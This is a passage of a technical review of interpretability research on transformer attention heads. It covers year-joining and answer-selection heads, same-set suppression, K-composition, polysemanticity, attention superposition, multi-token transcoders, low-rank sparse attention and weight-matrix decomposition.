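The researchers then put different years into one fixed prompt, and the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the heatmaps nor the attributions had shown this limit, and Luger and colleagues don't explain it. The label "joins split years" is nearly right, since only 13 of 1,000 years are missing. But attributions for a few examples, such as 1776, can't show where a behaviour stops, so finding the limit took a sweep over many inputs.

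### More than multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues found heads that select the right option in a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary text, and none of its top examples was a multiple-choice question. The heatmaps gave only a vague idea of the head's function, and PCA showed no clusters.

The attributions were more useful. In every example examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a key feature that marks content as relevant with a query feature that is active when the model is about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content is the correct answer. The same pattern held in a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, although the active features were completely different each time.

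To see whether these are one function or many, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and searched for other features that point the same way after the same multiplication. Features that are almost perpendicular in the residual stream can become nearly parallel after this step. For example, if a key matrix adds the first two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 1, and the head treats them identically. The features closest to "correct answer" were other kinds of relevant content. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

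Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad function, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

Kamath and colleagues similarly found that the heads that compare a banana with its stated colour also respond to whether "18+5=23" is correct. Someone who had seen only the banana prompt might have called them colour heads. In the arithmetic prompt, a query feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the "5".

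The explanation of multiple choice is open to question. The LessWrong post *Correct Answer Features Cannot Explain Multiple Choice* tests only Llama 3 models, on prompts with the question first and with the options first. When the options come first, the causal mask prevents their tokens from holding any information about the question, so no option can carry a "correct answer" feature for it. The post concedes that a "correct answer" circuit could use the same heads as the circuit for options-first prompts, in which case the analysis would fail to separate the two.

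### The odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd", but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues typed in sentences to investigate. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

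They then generated 185 sentences that each name five cities and claim that all are in one country, though one is abroad. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

The mechanism is visible in the head's queries and keys. After subtracting the average over countries, the researchers compared each country's query with the keys of cities. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

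The head can therefore favor the foreign city by suppressing the scores of the domestic ones, and it doesn't need a special match between a country and a foreign city. Suppose the four domestic cities have scores of −2 and the foreign one has a score of 0. Among these five tokens, softmax gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. Luger and colleagues call this mechanism same-set suppression.

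On ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's examples don't involve places, and in others all the places belong to the same region. The researchers believe they have found only part of what the head does with places.

### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

One of the confusing examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia that mentions Ivory Coast once. The head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair was an "Ivory Coast" feature at "Ivory", on the query side, and a "Zambian" feature at "a", on the key side. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text and measured the weight on "a" again.

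| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | median 0.27 |

The drop for Zambia and Lusaka fits same-set suppression. But the typical African country also attended to "a" much less than Ivory Coast did, so suppression explains the low values better than it explains the 0.87.

The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so an earlier part of the model must have put the Zambian feature there. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers searched for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head responds to.

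Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output changes the keys of a later head. Suppose the earlier head g copies from position m to position j, and the later head h attends from position i to position j. Ignoring normalisation, the score of head h then includes the term

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\;A^{g}_{jm}\;x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{h})^{T}W_K^{h}\;W_O^{g}W_V^{g}\,x_m$$

The token at position m ("chikumbuso") affects this score although the heatmap of head h has no bright cell for it.

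An example with invented numbers, chosen to resemble the real weights, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the earlier head attends to "chikumbuso" with a weight of 0.9 and copies a Zambian feature of strength 2, which adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at "a". To score "a", the later head multiplies this 1.8 by 1.5 if the query is about Ivory Coast and by −1 if it is about Zambia. Nothing else contributes to the score, and the exponentials of all other scores add up to 2.

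| Case | Score of "a" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Zambia | −1.8 | 0.08 |
| Either one, without the earlier head | 0 | 0.33 |

Luger and colleagues don't report an experiment like the one in the last row. Swapping the country changed the query, but removing the earlier head's output at "a" would test the link between the two heads directly.

Literal induction also relies on K-composition, since a previous-token head supplies part of the key. In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the position from which the later head attends. In V-composition, the later head copies information that the earlier head moved, as when "stopped" received the colour of the car through "car" in the rollout example. Elhage and colleagues describe a V-composed pair as a virtual attention head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns.

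### Several functions in one head

A unit with several unrelated functions is polysemantic. The line-width head is an unusually clear example. Successor heads are another example, as He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. These heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also take part in forming acronyms and in copying.

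Polysemantic neurons are common in MLPs. Researchers explain them by superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several neurons. Luger and colleagues argue that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

Suppose one neuron responds to both years and split words. Its output is a single number times a fixed direction, so it adds the same vector in both cases, for example (1, 0). Later layers can distinguish the two cases only by combining its output with that of other neurons. A head's output can point in many directions, so it can add (1, 0) for a year and (0, 1) for a split word, and later layers can distinguish the cases from this head's output alone.

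Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether other heads share the line-width head's functions. As a direct test, they suggest building three heads that each perform one of the functions and checking whether their outputs add up to the original head's.

### One function in several heads

Attention superposition is the case where a function is spread over several heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small example. The model has to complete a sequence such as "3 … 4 0", where the right answer depends on both the 3 and the 4. One head raises every answer that goes with a 3, and the other raises every answer that goes with a 4. With made-up values, the contributions look like this:

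| Answer that belongs to | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither head can identify the answer by itself, and a heatmap of either one would suggest a vaguer function than the two perform together.

Luger and colleagues suspect that large models contain such cases, but they know of no confirmed example. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are considered together. Haiku's line-breaking heads don't meet this standard, because each can be interpreted on its own.

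### Functions that need many dimensions

Even a head with only one function may be hard to describe, because that function may need many dimensions in the QK circuit, the OV circuit or both. Suppose a head's QK circuit had only one dimension, so that every query and key was a single number and the score was their product. Every positive query would score highest with the largest key, and every negative query with the smallest, so the head could pick out at most two different keys. An induction head that matches three different words therefore needs at least two dimensions in its QK circuit.

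Two dimensions are enough in principle for any number of words, because each word can have its own direction on a circle. But with 100 evenly spaced directions, a perfect match scores 1 and the nearest wrong word scores 0.998. Widening that gap enough to be useful requires either very long vectors or more dimensions. The OV circuit has a similar constraint, since a head that writes in only one direction can't copy many different words.

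Luger and colleagues think that most attention functions may fit into two to six dimensions, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The properties Lee and colleagues studied fall on both sides of that range, from one direction for a category to nine or ten for an object's name. The answer-selection head might perform a single function that needs many dimensions. If so, splitting it into smaller parts would make the parts easier to read but hide what they have in common.

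### Multi-token transcoders

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to learn better ones. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer with a large set of features. Each feature f measures one property at the source position, moves it along a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it in one direction d_f:

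$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\,A^{(h)}_{ij}\Big)\,a_f(x_j)$$

Here a_f(x_j) is the feature's strength at position j, and λ_{f,h} is its loading on head h. If a feature has a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads, and those heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the mixed weight is 0.4. Loadings can be negative, and many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it.

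Some of the 100,000 features on an 18-layer model were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

The researchers also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. A version with fewer choices would probably do somewhat worse anyway, so the decline in interpretability is perhaps the stronger evidence. In another experiment, on value vectors from two layers, one shared dictionary needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. This suggests that some functions are also spread across layers.

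Multi-token transcoders use the original model's attention patterns, so they can show what information moves and from where, but not why the heads attended there. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns by pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature. These one-dimensional pairs didn't reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the researchers added. Jermyn and colleagues present all these results as preliminary.

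### Low-rank sparse attention

He et al. replaced each attention layer with many more, smaller heads. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), learns new QK circuits and gives each small head a one-dimensional OV circuit. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and 64 are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, and 128 are active per token.

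For the prompt "36+62=", six of these small heads in Llama carried the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. The three for the first number responded to

- numbers from 27 to 43,
- numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and
- numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. A heatmap of an original head would show attention to "36" without revealing these separate tests.

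About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to several original heads. One that copies only the word "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads in Pythia's layer 5. Those two heads have similar functions and both contribute to the copying, so this is not an example of a function that no single head reveals.

Limiting each small head to one output dimension also separates functions that may belong together. He et al. list separate small heads for induction on "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. Luger et al. suggest that such copying might be easier to understand as one function with many dimensions, and they make the same objection to multi-token transcoders.

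The QK circuits remain a problem. Accuracy fell when He and colleagues reduced the circuits' dimensions, so they kept the original number of dimensions and let groups of small heads share one QK circuit. Pythia's 6,000 small heads have only 96 independent QK circuits per layer, and the small heads in a group sometimes have no clear relation. Most of the small heads were also inactive, and early attempts to find Q- or K-composition between them failed.

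### Splitting the weights themselves

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire split a model's own weight matrices into simple parts instead of training a replacement for a layer. Training favours parts that the model can do without on most texts, even when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded parts to ablate.

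A part of the query matrix reads one direction V from the residual stream and writes a vector U^h into the query of each head h. The parts of the key matrix work the same way. Up to scaling, the attention score of head h is then a sum over pairs of parts:

$$s^{h}_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (x_i \cdot V_{Q,c})\,\big(U^{h}_{Q,c}\big)^{T} R_{\tau}\,U^{h}_{K,c'}\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

R_τ is the RoPE rotation for tokens that are τ positions apart. All heads share the same V, so one pair can affect the scores of several heads at once. The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The table describes three pairs in the model's layer 1, with layers and heads counted from 0.

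| Attends from | Attends to | Where the pair is strong |
|---|---|---|
| almost any token | the previous token and other recent ones | most heads, especially head 1 |
| almost any token | punctuation, line breaks and some common words | almost every head, at different distances |
| verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "it" | mainly head 3, a little in head 5 |

Head 1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. It also attends to punctuation and line breaks, so it has several functions, each of which it shares with other heads.

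Ablating the part of the query that matches recent tokens strongly reduced attention to them in every head that had attended to them. Ablating other parts of the query had no visible effect on it. The heads also seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, although the evidence for this is weak. That would help explain why the model uses several heads for one attention pattern, since each head can copy only a limited number of dimensions.

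The ablation is good evidence that one computation spans several heads, but it isn't the confirmed example Luger and colleagues are looking for, because head 1's heatmap already shows the previous-token pattern. The parts are also less precise than their labels suggest. For example, the pair that links "is" to "it" often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Explaining a case like "Ivory" and "a" would require knowing how parts in different attention layers combine, which Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet studied.
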